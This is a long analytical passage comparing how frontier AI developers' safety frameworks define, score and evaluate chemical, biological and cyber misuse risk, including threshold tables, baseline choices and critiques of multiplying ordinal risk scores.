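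Google requires safeguards against misuse only for outside release, not for internal use or further development. It considers ordinary controls such as background checks sufficient against misuse by its own staff. OpenAI, by contrast, halts development at its Critical level even if it has no plans to release the model.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) used to be the best-known scale. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, applied the term to both models and the safeguards around them. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept "ASL" for the safeguards and described dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds. ASL-3, for example, became a set of safeguards, and a threshold determined when a model needed them.

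In its list of Responsible Scaling Policy versions, Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0, from February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is version 3.4 and took effect on 8 July. Anthropic no longer lists in advance the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as the name for protections it already has.

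Anthropic found in March 2025 that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into a single series of levels, so its current policy lists separate thresholds. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls these CB-1 and CB-2 in the reports it publishes with new models, although the policy doesn't use those labels.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and deploy it. Anthropic gives no baseline for "significantly", so it isn't clear whether the comparison is with a search engine or with last year's models.

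Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers new weapons and is the most precise of the four companies' definitions. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top universities. Its task includes every step from designing the agent to releasing it. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred, and if the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, in version 3.3, to match more closely the danger it had in mind.

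For CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model weights. For CB-2, it plans equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, and it will advise governments on detecting and responding to such threats early. Neither plan includes halting development.

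Anthropic separately recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. For example, it says a developer at CB-2 should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past its safeguards reliably. That would probably require security around RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks by users. Its other thresholds concern misaligned AI and the automation of research. An Anthropic model could therefore be capable of helping a hacker without having crossed any misuse threshold in the policy.

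### Meta's moderate, high and critical

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of what Meta previously called its Frontier AI Framework. It lists catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent and describes one or more threat scenarios that could lead to each. Meta then tests whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. It rates the model "moderate or lower" if it couldn't, and high if deploying it could.

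There are three chemical and biological outcomes:

- CB 1 is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill.
- CB 2 is the spread of high-impact weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled people.
- CB 3 is the development of a biological weapon with new abilities by highly skilled people.

Meta's labels are easy to confuse with Anthropic's. Anthropic's CB-2 covers new weapons, which Meta puts under CB 3. Meta's numbers identify outcomes rather than levels of danger, and any of the outcomes can lead to a high rating. A model that helps a small, unskilled group make a known weapon would be rated high, and so would a model that helps experts design a new one.

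The three cyber outcomes have the same structure. They are breaking into an organisation with typical defences, finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software, and carrying out fraud and extortion on a very large scale. In each case, the attack must take significantly less money or time than it would without frontier AI.

Meta rates a model critical in either of two cases. In the first, continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, even before release. In the second, deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the deployment it has planned. Suppose a model makes a scenario possible that no other tool does. Meta would rate it high if it ran the model on its own servers, where filters and monitoring can contain the danger, but critical if it planned to publish the weights and users could remove the safeguards.

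This makes Meta's critical level a rating of a model together with a release plan. Meta describes its thresholds as the overall risk before mitigation, but applying this part of the critical level requires first deciding whether mitigation would work. The rating is therefore not a pure measure of inherent risk as defined earlier.

Both high and critical models need tighter control of access to the weights. Meta can deploy either one only with safeguards that reduce its risk to that of a moderate model. If a model is critical because no safeguards would work under the planned deployment, Meta would have to choose a more restricted deployment. Meta can continue developing a critical model only if the catastrophic risk is within acceptable levels.

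### Biological and cyber levels compared

The following tables compare how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta define their levels. The consequences listed for OpenAI come from its Preparedness Framework.

Biological misuse:

| Level | Attacker | Task | Baseline | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novice with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Security for the weights; safeguards before outside release |
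| OpenAI Critical | Expert, or no person if the model does the work | Develop a dangerous new threat, or fully automate making a regulated or new one | None stated | Halt to development until OpenAI specifies strict enough safeguards |
| Google Tracked | People with low to medium resources | Scenarios with significant harm | No generative AI | Safeguards and a risk review before outside release |
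| Google Critical | People with low to medium resources | Scenarios with severe harm | No generative AI | As for Tracked, plus a safety case and security level 2+ |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain a weapon of catastrophic potential, and deploy it | None stated | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-funded, scientifically trained team | Design and deploy a new weapon | Best AI models of 2023 | Equally strong protections over more uses; advice to governments |
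| Meta high | From small unskilled groups to experts | Any of five scenarios | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Security for the weights; release only if safeguards cut the risk to moderate |
| Meta critical | As for high | A scenario that development itself advances, or that safeguards can't contain in the planned release | As for high | As for high, plus limits on development |

Cyber misuse:

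| Level | Attacker | Task | Baseline | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | None named | Automate attacks on reasonably defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Existing bottlenecks, with no date | Security for the weights; safeguards before outside release and large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical | No person needed | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or run new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None stated | Halt to development until OpenAI specifies strict enough safeguards |
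| Google Critical | None named | High-impact attacks with severe harm | No generative AI | Safeguards, a safety case and security level 2+ |
| Anthropic | No threshold | | | |
| Meta high | None named | Major break-ins, exploitation of unknown flaws, or mass fraud | Cost and time without frontier AI | Security for the weights; release only if safeguards cut the risk to moderate |
| Meta critical | As for high | A scenario that development itself advances, or that safeguards can't contain in the planned release | As for high | As for high, plus limits on development |

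Developers define the attacker much better for biology than for cyber. OpenAI's Tier 2 is the only cyber level that names an attacker, and its term, "small organizations", could mean a criminal gang or a team of professional security researchers.

### The effect of the baselines

The baselines look similar because all of them leave out the newest AI models. They still leave out different things.

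OpenAI's baseline includes everything that existed in 2021, including the AI of the time, and excludes everything later, even ordinary laboratory equipment. Google instead excludes generative AI. Read literally, its baseline includes today's equipment but not software that uses generative AI to design proteins. Meta excludes only "general-purpose AI", so its baseline includes the specialised protein software.

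Meta also uses its baseline for a different purpose, in a "net new" test that decides which outcomes its framework covers. An outcome counts only if attackers can't currently achieve it, at that scale or cost, with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. OpenAI uses a similar "net new" test to choose which areas to track, and acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly informed its criteria. However, OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.

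An invented experiment shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose 60% of participants complete a task with a new model and today's other tools, and the success of the comparison group depends on what it is allowed to use:

| What the comparison group has | Succeed without the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | 10% | 50 points |
| Today's tools without generative AI (Google) | 15% | 45 points |
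| Today's tools without general-purpose AI (Meta) | 20% | 40 points |
| Today's tools and the best AI models of 2023 (Anthropic's CB-2) | 30% | 30 points |
| Today's tools and every model already available | 50% | 10 points |

None of the companies says how many points of uplift would be enough. If they all chose 35, the model would reach the threshold against the first three baselines but not against the 2023 one. Five of the points measured against the 2021 baseline also come from five years of progress in ordinary tools, not from the model. An experimenter could avoid this by limiting both groups to the tools of 2021 and giving one group the model as well.

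The fixed baselines show when small improvements add up to a large one. But once one freely available model passes the threshold, every equally capable model passes too, even if it adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. Google deals with this by considering other public models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That order seems right because the level still shows how much AI as a whole has changed the threat.

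Meta's list could also shrink as the baseline moves. If ordinary software made mass fraud just as cheap without AI, the fraud would no longer count as net new, though it would be just as harmful.

### Whether the levels measure risk or ability

One simple way to tell what a level measures is to ask whether it would change if the world changed while the model stayed the same. If a new vaccine made a known biological agent much less deadly, a model that can coach a novice in making the agent would be as capable as before but would pose less risk.

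Under OpenAI's wording, the model would still be High because the novice can still create the known threat. It would also still be in Tier 2. OpenAI calls these "risk tiers", but "capability tiers" would be more accurate, since OpenAI says they "concretely describe things an AI system might be able to help someone do". News coverage can add to the confusion, as when Fortune wrote about "high risk" and "critical risk" models in version 2, where High and Critical are capability thresholds.

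Google's rating could fall from Critical to Tracked, because its levels depend on the size of the expected harm. Google uses the word "capability" in the names of its levels, but its definitions are closer to risk than those of the company that uses the word "risk". However, Google also says that each level represents the minimum abilities a model needs to cause the harm. It might choose those abilities once and then test only for them, in which case the vaccine would change the rating only when Google next reviewed its scenarios.

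Anthropic's thresholds mainly describe what a model can do, but the weapon involved must also have catastrophic potential. A good enough vaccine could remove that potential, so whether a model meets a threshold also depends on how much harm the weapon could still do.

Meta's "risk thresholds" are harder to classify. They mostly describe what a model could contribute to a scenario, so an increase in the number of would-be attackers wouldn't change a model's level. The release plan can change it, however, because Meta tests a model with whatever tools its users would have. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it also retrains the model on dangerous subjects to find the upper limit of its abilities. The same model could therefore be rated moderate as a hosted service and high as a download.

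### One model on all four scales

A hypothetical model can coach a novice through making a known biological weapon but can't help experts devise a new one. It gives advice but can't run a laboratory by itself.

On OpenAI's scales, this model is High and Tier 2. It would be Critical and Tier 3 only if it could also make the agent without human involvement. It crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but not CB-2, if it helps with deployment as well as production. OpenAI's High requires only that the novice can "create" the threat. A model that coaches someone through making an agent, but gives no useful help with releasing it, could therefore be High for OpenAI and below CB-1 for Anthropic.

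This description doesn't give enough information to determine Google's level. If the extra expected harm is severe, the model reaches the Critical level. If attacks would probably kill fewer people, it might reach only the Tracked level, and if hardly anyone would attempt an attack, perhaps neither. Google would also have to decide whether the novice has "low to medium" resources, which are different from skill, so a wealthy beginner or a poor biologist could be hard to classify.

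Meta would probably rate the model high, because it could help a small, unskilled group with complex biological work, which is one of the scenarios under CB 1. Meta would rate it critical if the model alone made an attack by such a group possible and Meta planned to publish the weights without any effective safeguard.

So one model can be rated High, Tier 2, Critical, CB-1 and high even when the developers agree about what it can do. If the model instead helped a well-funded team of experts design a new pathogen but was too technical for a novice to use, OpenAI would rate it Critical, one level up. Meta would still rate it high, under a different scenario. Anthropic would say it had not crossed CB-1, but had crossed CB-2 if it could replace the specialist the team would otherwise need. It might reach neither of Google's CBRN levels, because both cover only attackers with low to medium resources.

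## What happens when frameworks score several factors and combine them?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each place a model on a single scale for each type of misuse. Some other developers rate several factors separately, such as how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and most then combine the ratings. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine include capability thresholds. The other three, from NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver, rate separate factors instead. Microsoft has thresholds but also considers facts about the outside world when assigning a level.

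Separate ratings show whether a developer is worried because an attack is likely or because it would be catastrophic. Combining them is harder, because a rating of "3 out of 5" isn't a quantity in the same sense as the probabilities and deaths that the formula in the first section multiplies.

### NVIDIA's score out of 64

NVIDIA wasn't developing frontier models when it published its framework in August 2025, but it wanted a process that could cover them. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes two stages. In the first, staff score a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. For intended use, retail scores 1 and defence scores 4. For capabilities, detecting objects in pictures scores 1, discovering molecules 3, and a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" 5. The highest of the three scores becomes the model's category.

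Every frontier model therefore starts in category 5, where an independent committee has to approve a detailed risk assessment. Ordinary safeguards can't lower the category, but technical restrictions that limit the model to a well-tested use can lower it to 4. The category mainly determines how much scrutiny a model gets and who approves it. It isn't a threat rating or a risk rating, because it doesn't cover who might attack or how much harm they could do.

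Taking the highest score is fairly safe because it assumes only that a 3 for autonomy is about as worrying as a 3 for intended use. But it puts a model scoring 3, 3 and 3 in the same category as one scoring 3, 1 and 1.

In the second stage, NVIDIA's engineers list the hazards a product could create and score each one with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

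| Factor | Part | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | 1 (very low probability), 2, 3 or 4 (high probability) |
| Severity | Duration | 0.5 (transient), 1 (intermittent) or 2 (permanent) |
| Severity | Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual), 1 (rapid) or 2 (instantaneous) |
| Observability | Detectability | 0.5 (easy to detect), 1 (hard to detect) or 2 (latent) |
| Observability | Predictability | 0.5 (localised), 1 (uniform) or 2 (random) |

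Each of the three factors runs from 1 to 4, so the product runs from 1 to 64. NVIDIA scores each hazard before safeguards (the inherent rating) and after them (the residual rating).

This is a risk rating in form. Likelihood covers both whether someone attempts an attack and whether it succeeds, so it combines threat and vulnerability in one number. But severity leaves out the size of the harm. Suppose a poisoning kills one person instantly and an epidemic kills a million people over a year. Both harms are permanent, so each gets 2 points for that. The poisoning gets another 2 for being instant, for a severity of 4, while the epidemic gets only 0.5 because it builds gradually, for a severity of 2.5. If the other scores are equal, the poisoning's risk rating is 60% higher than the epidemic's.

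Observability isn't part of the formula in the first section. Scoring it makes sense for a mechanical fault, which is more dangerous if nobody notices it. With misuse, early detection mostly matters because it stops an attack or limits the damage, so it already affects vulnerability and consequence. Scoring it separately risks counting the same benefit twice.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. Its risk score starts at 49 and falls to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark to its output. No combination of scores in their table gives 49 (the nearest is 48), though this hardly matters in a template. The drop from 49 to 5 is easy to misread as a 90% cut in risk, but the frequency score can only change by a factor of four, while the real probability of a hazard could change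 by a factor of a thousand.

### Why ordinal scores can't be multiplied

An ordinal scale ranks levels without measuring the distance between them, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying scores treats it as exactly twice as bad, which can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Two invented attack scenarios each have scores from 1 to 5 for threat, vulnerability and consequence. In this example, level 2 for threat or vulnerability means a probability of 0.2, level 3 means 0.3 and so on, and consequence level *n* means 10 to the power *n* deaths.

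| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Product of scores | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 4,000 |
| Scenario B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 |

B has the higher score, but A's expected harm is about 44 times greater. In the scoring, consequence level 5 counts as less than twice as bad as level 3, although it represents a hundred times as many deaths.

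The product can also rank the risks correctly. If each consequence level added a thousand deaths, A would have 0.2 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 200 expected deaths and B would have 0.3 × 0.3 × 3,000 = 270, so B would be the bigger risk. Both versions have the same levels in the same order, so a reader who sees only 20 and 27 can't tell which version the rater had in mind, and the rater may not have decided.

Some comparisons hold whatever the levels stand for. A scenario that scores 3, 3 and 5 is at least as bad as both A and B, because it scores at least as high on every factor. A and B can't be ranked this way, because each scores higher than the other on at least one factor. People most want a combined score in cases like this.

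One way to fix this is to use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, as Levine (2012) recommends in *Improving Risk Matrices*. Suppose each step means ten times more on all three scales, and level 5 for threat and vulnerability means a probability of 1. Scenario A then has 0.001 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 0.1 expected deaths, and Scenario B has 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1. Adding the scores gives 9 for both, which correctly ranks them as equal, while multiplying them still gives 20 and 27. Addition is the right operation on these scales because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities.

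### Cox's two papers

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, is the best-known critic of these methods and published two papers on them in 2008. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* is about tables that assign a priority to each combination of frequency and severity. Companies and governments had widely adopted these tables, but Cox found little research on whether they improved decisions.

"What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (Cox, 2008) shows that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks often fall in the same cell. Two people can also rate the same hazard differently, because placing an uncertain harm in one severity category requires judging how much weight to give the worst outcomes.

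Cox found that a matrix can do worse than picking at random when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. For example, a matrix might call frequency and severity "high" above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rate a hazard low if neither is high and medium if one is. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 then gets a low rating, although its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with frequency 0.7 and severity 0.05 gets a medium rating, although its risk is only 0.035, a quarter of the first hazard's.

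AI misuse probably has this pattern. Fraud and minor hacking are common and usually do limited damage, while a biological attack that killed thousands would be extremely rare. A coarse table is therefore least reliable for comparing the harms that developers have to weigh against each other.

Cox's second paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, raises objections that apply even when the three factors are real numbers. One is that attackers choose targets partly by looking for weakness, so threat depends on vulnerability, and an analyst can't estimate the two separately and then multiply them.

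An invented example with two buildings shows the effect. An attack on the first succeeds with probability 0.8, and an attack on the second with probability 0.2. A successful attack on either kills 100 people. An analyst knows that someone will attack one of the buildings this year but doesn't know which one, so the analyst assigns each a threat of 0.5.

| | Expected deaths if the choice is random | Expected deaths if the attacker picks the weaker building |
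|---|---|---|
| Before any new protection | 40 + 10 = 50 | 80 |
| After cutting the first building's vulnerability to 0.1 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 20 |

The analyst underestimates the danger at the start because the attacker isn't choosing at random. The new protection then makes the second building the weaker of the two, so the attacker switches to it. An analyst who kept the threat at 0.5 for each building would miss the switch and misjudge the value of protecting the second building next.

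When one AI model refuses a request, people can try another, so if one developer improves its refusals, attackers may move to the model with the weakest safeguards. A developer that scores only its own products will miss this shift.

Cox also argued that risk scores can't show how to divide a budget, because they leave out what each protection costs and how the benefits of two protections may overlap. He preferred models in which the defender acts first and the attacker then chooses the best response. The National Academies' review, mentioned in the first section, also raised the concern that the three factors aren't independent.

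### Tables in place of arithmetic

Naver and Microsoft decide in advance what each combination of factors means instead of multiplying scores. This avoids false arithmetic, but the people who write a table of these combinations still have to justify every entry.

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) has a two-by-two table for misuse. One axis is whether the system has a general or special purpose, with biochemical weapons as the example of a special use. The other is whether the need for safety guardrails is low or high.

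| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until Naver adds safety measures |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver labels the first cell "low risk" and the last "high risk", but the table mainly gives instructions and doesn't estimate how many attackers exist or how much harm they could cause. The two sides also may not be separate factors, because a system's purpose largely determines whether it needs guardrails.

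Naver replaced this table in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) rates services instead of models, since the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Naver first checks whether a service belongs to one of the high-impact areas defined in South Korea's AI Basic Act. Services in these areas are rated "high" risk if their possible impact on people is high, and "notable" if it is low. Any other service is rated notable if its scope is broad, and low if its scope is narrow and its impact is small. Services rated high need an impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards.

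The possible impacts fall under life and physical safety, economic value, and unjust discrimination. The new text doesn't mention weapons. It also has no rating for attackers or the likelihood of harm, so the result is closest to a consequence rating, adjusted for where people use the service. The 2024 table was crude, but it did include instructions for staff on what to do about a system that could help make a weapon.

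Microsoft uses a finer scale of low, medium, high and critical. Its levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depend on two things at once, the skill of the person the model helps and the kind of weapon. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) presents them as a list, but they fit into a grid:

| Who gets help | Known weapon | New weapon | Highly dangerous new weapon |
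|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a doctorate | Medium | High | Critical |
| Person with a science or technology education | High | Not stated | Not stated |
| Low-skilled person | Critical | Not stated | Not stated |

The level rises as the attacker's skill falls, presumably because far more people have little training than have a doctorate. It also rises with the novelty and danger of the weapon. The grid therefore reflects both threat and consequence without requiring a number for either. The cells also differ in how much help the model must give. "Some assistance" to an expert with a known weapon is enough for medium, while high requires "meaningful uplift". Microsoft doesn't say how it would rate a model that gave an expert a great deal of help with a known weapon.

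These are capability levels whose order reflects a judgment about risk. But Microsoft can adjust them through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which covers social and institutional factors that affect whether harm happens, and how much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weights models. Microsoft gives no formula and says only that the results "may also inform" the level. An outsider who sees a medium rating can't tell whether the model lacks the capability for a high one or whether Microsoft lowered the rating because of these other factors.

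Microsoft rates each model before and after safeguards. It calls the first rating "pre-mitigation", but the holistic assessment behind it includes the effect of potential system-level mitigations, so the rating may already reflect some safeguards. Refusals can also lower the second rating, because a model that "does not respond" to questions about such weapons meets the definition of low even if it could answer them. Microsoft calls both results capability ratings, although the second partly measures how well the safeguards work.

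If the rating is still high or critical with safeguards in place, Microsoft adds more. It will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

### Cohere's separate ratings

Cohere mainly sells AI to businesses, and it rates likelihood and severity separately for each harm and each use. Cohere (2025) gives four examples in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*:

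| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination when a model summarises job applicants' CVs | High | High |
| Insecure code written for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Low | Very high |
| Code for spreading malware | Low | High to very high |

Cohere never combines the likelihood and severity columns, so it avoids the arithmetic problem. These are full risk ratings, since likelihood includes whether anyone would try to misuse the model and severity covers the harm. The ratings also depend on where the models are deployed. The last two likelihoods are low because employers usually control what staff may do with company systems, and Cohere says the same models in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

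Cohere can't tell from the table which harm to deal with first, since malware is less likely than insecure code but could be worse, so it has to make that judgment elsewhere. It considers a new model acceptable to release if evaluations show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. This test works only if the earlier models were safe enough and the new one can't do anything importantly different.

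Cohere deliberately leaves out weapons of mass destruction. It focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and in February 2025 it argued that research on AI and biological weapons didn't cover the whole chain of steps in an attack or systematically compare models with the internet. Those criticisms were fair, but a rare catastrophe can't be observed before it first happens, so a rule that requires observation will miss the worst cases until it is too late to prevent them.

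### Shanghai's three factors

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, built their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework around three factors: the deployment environment (where and how people use a model), the threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do to bring it about).

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this analysis to seven areas, among them cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, and assigns a coloured zone in each. Green allows routine deployment with monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development, deployment or both. None of the models it covers reached the red zone. For biology and chemistry, the researchers couldn't rule out that most belonged in yellow, and they said any firmer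 claim would need detailed threat modelling.

In the first section's terms, the threat source and the enabling capability together make up the threat. The environment influences who can reach the model and what obstacles they face, so it affects both threat and vulnerability. None of the three factors measures how many people would be hurt, so the analysis is closer to a threat rating than a risk rating, although the researchers call the results risk zones.

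The three factors make more sense as conditions that must all be met than as scores to be combined, because a model that can design a pathogen doesn't help terrorists who can't access the model.

### The Global Risk Index

Biological AI tools, which do things like design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate, come from many small teams around the world, and there are too many for anyone to examine them all. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 of these tools in eight categories, developed across 76 countries. They picked 57 of the most advanced for scoring (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

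Each tool gets a rating for its misuse-relevant capabilities and another for its maturity and availability. Together these produce a composite score with three bands:

| Band | Meaning | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action | 15 | 26% |
| Green | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The red and amber counts come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, and the green count is the remainder. Several of the red tools can do things like predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Over 60% of the red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source. The 23% applies only to the 57 tools chosen for scoring, so it doesn't show that nearly a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous.

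The index measures only part of threat, despite its name. Capability and availability show the means a tool could give an attacker, but not whether anyone wants to use it, how well laboratories and hospitals could respond, or how many people an attack would kill. The capability score may indirectly reflect consequence, since a tool for pandemic pathogens is more worrying than one for minor diseases.

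Availability is worth rating separately because it mostly changes in one direction. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall an open-source tool after its release. A tool can also become easier to misuse without changing, if AI agents start running it for people with little training, so a score from last year could be too low today. RAND is developing a continuously updated successor for this reason, along with a calculator that lets developers rate their own tools. RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate.

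### What each result measures

| Framework | What gets rated | How the ratings combine | What the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, first stage | Use, capabilities, autonomy | Highest score | Level of oversight |
| NVIDIA, second stage | Likelihood, severity, observability | Multiplication | Risk rating, without the size of the harm |
| NAVER, 2024 | Purpose, need for guardrails | Two-by-two table | Deployment instruction |
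| NAVER, 2026 | Domain, scope, impact | Table | Mostly a consequence rating |
| Microsoft | Capability, plus outside factors | Written levels and judgment | Capability rating that may reflect risk |
| Cohere | Likelihood, severity | None | Two halves of a risk rating |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Environment, threat source, capability | Three-factor analysis leading to a zone | Closer to a threat rating |
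| Global Risk Index | Capability, maturity and availability | Composite score | Rating of means, one part of threat |

Only NVIDIA's second stage and Cohere's table rate both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, though NVIDIA's severity score doesn't include casualties. None of the frameworks produces a pure threat rating, since none estimates how many people intend to attack.

### The case for rough scores

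The usual defence of rough scores is that better data don't exist. For example, nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks must prepare for capabilities and risks "that have not yet emerged". Similarly, Microsoft says that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while risk assessment for frontier AI is still immature. An exact probability could also give false confidence, because readers tend to forget how much guesswork went into it.

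This is a good argument for describing levels in words, as Microsoft does, but not for multiplying them. A score of 27 out of 125 looks as exact as a probability and depends on as much guesswork, but readers can't see the guesses. Scarce data also can't explain everything that is missing from the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median developer got 18%. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so much of what the median developer lacks is already being done by at least one company with the same shortage of data.

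Simkin and colleagues defend scoring on different grounds, arguing that the exact size of each risk provides little insight because people perceive risk differently, and that comparing risks across models is much more useful. A rough ranking is often enough to make a decision. The Global Risk Index is the best example, because its purpose is to choose which tools to examine in more depth. If a tool rated amber should have been red, the mistake would matter, but a reviewer could still catch it at the next stage. A developer that publishes a model's weights because of a mistaken score can't recall them.

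Badly combined scores rank risks in the wrong order. In the earlier example, a company that followed the scores would deal with scenario B first, because it scores 27 and the other scenario scores 20, even though B has 90 expected deaths and the other has 4,000.

Developers can rank risks without exact figures, though, by stating a range for each factor. Suppose an analyst is very unsure about both scenarios and gives these ranges:

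| | Threat | Vulnerability | Deaths if the attack succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 30,000 to 300,000 | 300 to 27,000 |
| Scenario B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 300 to 3,000 | 12 to 480 |

The death tolls are uncertain by a factor of ten, and the ranges for the two totals overlap a little. B is the bigger risk only if nearly every estimate for A is too high and nearly every estimate for B is too low, so the analyst can rank A first with some confidence. Anyone who disagrees can see which range to challenge.

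## What evidence decides a model's rating?

A level such as High or CB-1 describes what a person could do with a model in the real world. Testing that directly would mean helping somebody make a weapon, so developers test the model on harmless tasks that need similar skills. They compare the results with a cut-off score or an older model, then staff and senior managers judge what the results mean.

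The choice of tests comes from threat modelling, in which a developer and outside specialists work out how an attack might unfold and which steps would stop most attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the main kinds of assessment that follow:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with one whose risk the developer has already judged.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that specialists think most attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures.
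- A threat simulation imitates a large part of an attack, for example by giving novices a sequence of laboratory tasks with and without the model.

Relative assessments are usually the cheapest, since they rely mostly on automated question sets. Simulations with people are slow and expensive but most closely resemble a real attack. The Forum suggests moving to the more expensive kinds when the cheaper ones can't settle the question, but acknowledges that developers often run several at once.

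### From answers to a level

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released on 3 September, describes, for example, an automated virology test with 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and none of the false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's cut-off of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

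OpenAI calls the cut-off an "indicative threshold". A model above it answers this kind of question better than most virologists, but nobody has shown that a novice can make a weapon with its help, or that a novice can't do so with help from a slightly weaker model.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, suggests sorting tasks by difficulty. A model's level is then the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a chosen cut-off, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy tasks, 60% of moderate ones, 12% of hard ones and 1% of very hard ones. It would be rated as able to handle hard tasks with a 10% cut-off, but only moderate ones with a 50% cut-off. The lower cut-off makes sense if attackers can keep trying, because ten independent attempts at a hard task would have a 72% chance of at least one success.

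Irregular then compares the model's skills with the routes an attacker could take. The model poses a given risk if it has every skill needed for at least one route. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails can't attack a large company's network by itself, but the danger is much greater if it can also exploit software flaws and move between machines.

Experts can notice problems that a score doesn't reflect. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release. One of the model's answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening. But SecureBio's experts reviewed the answer and weren't sure it would work in practice, because they had concerns about its efficiency and reliability.

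### What a pass or a fail shows

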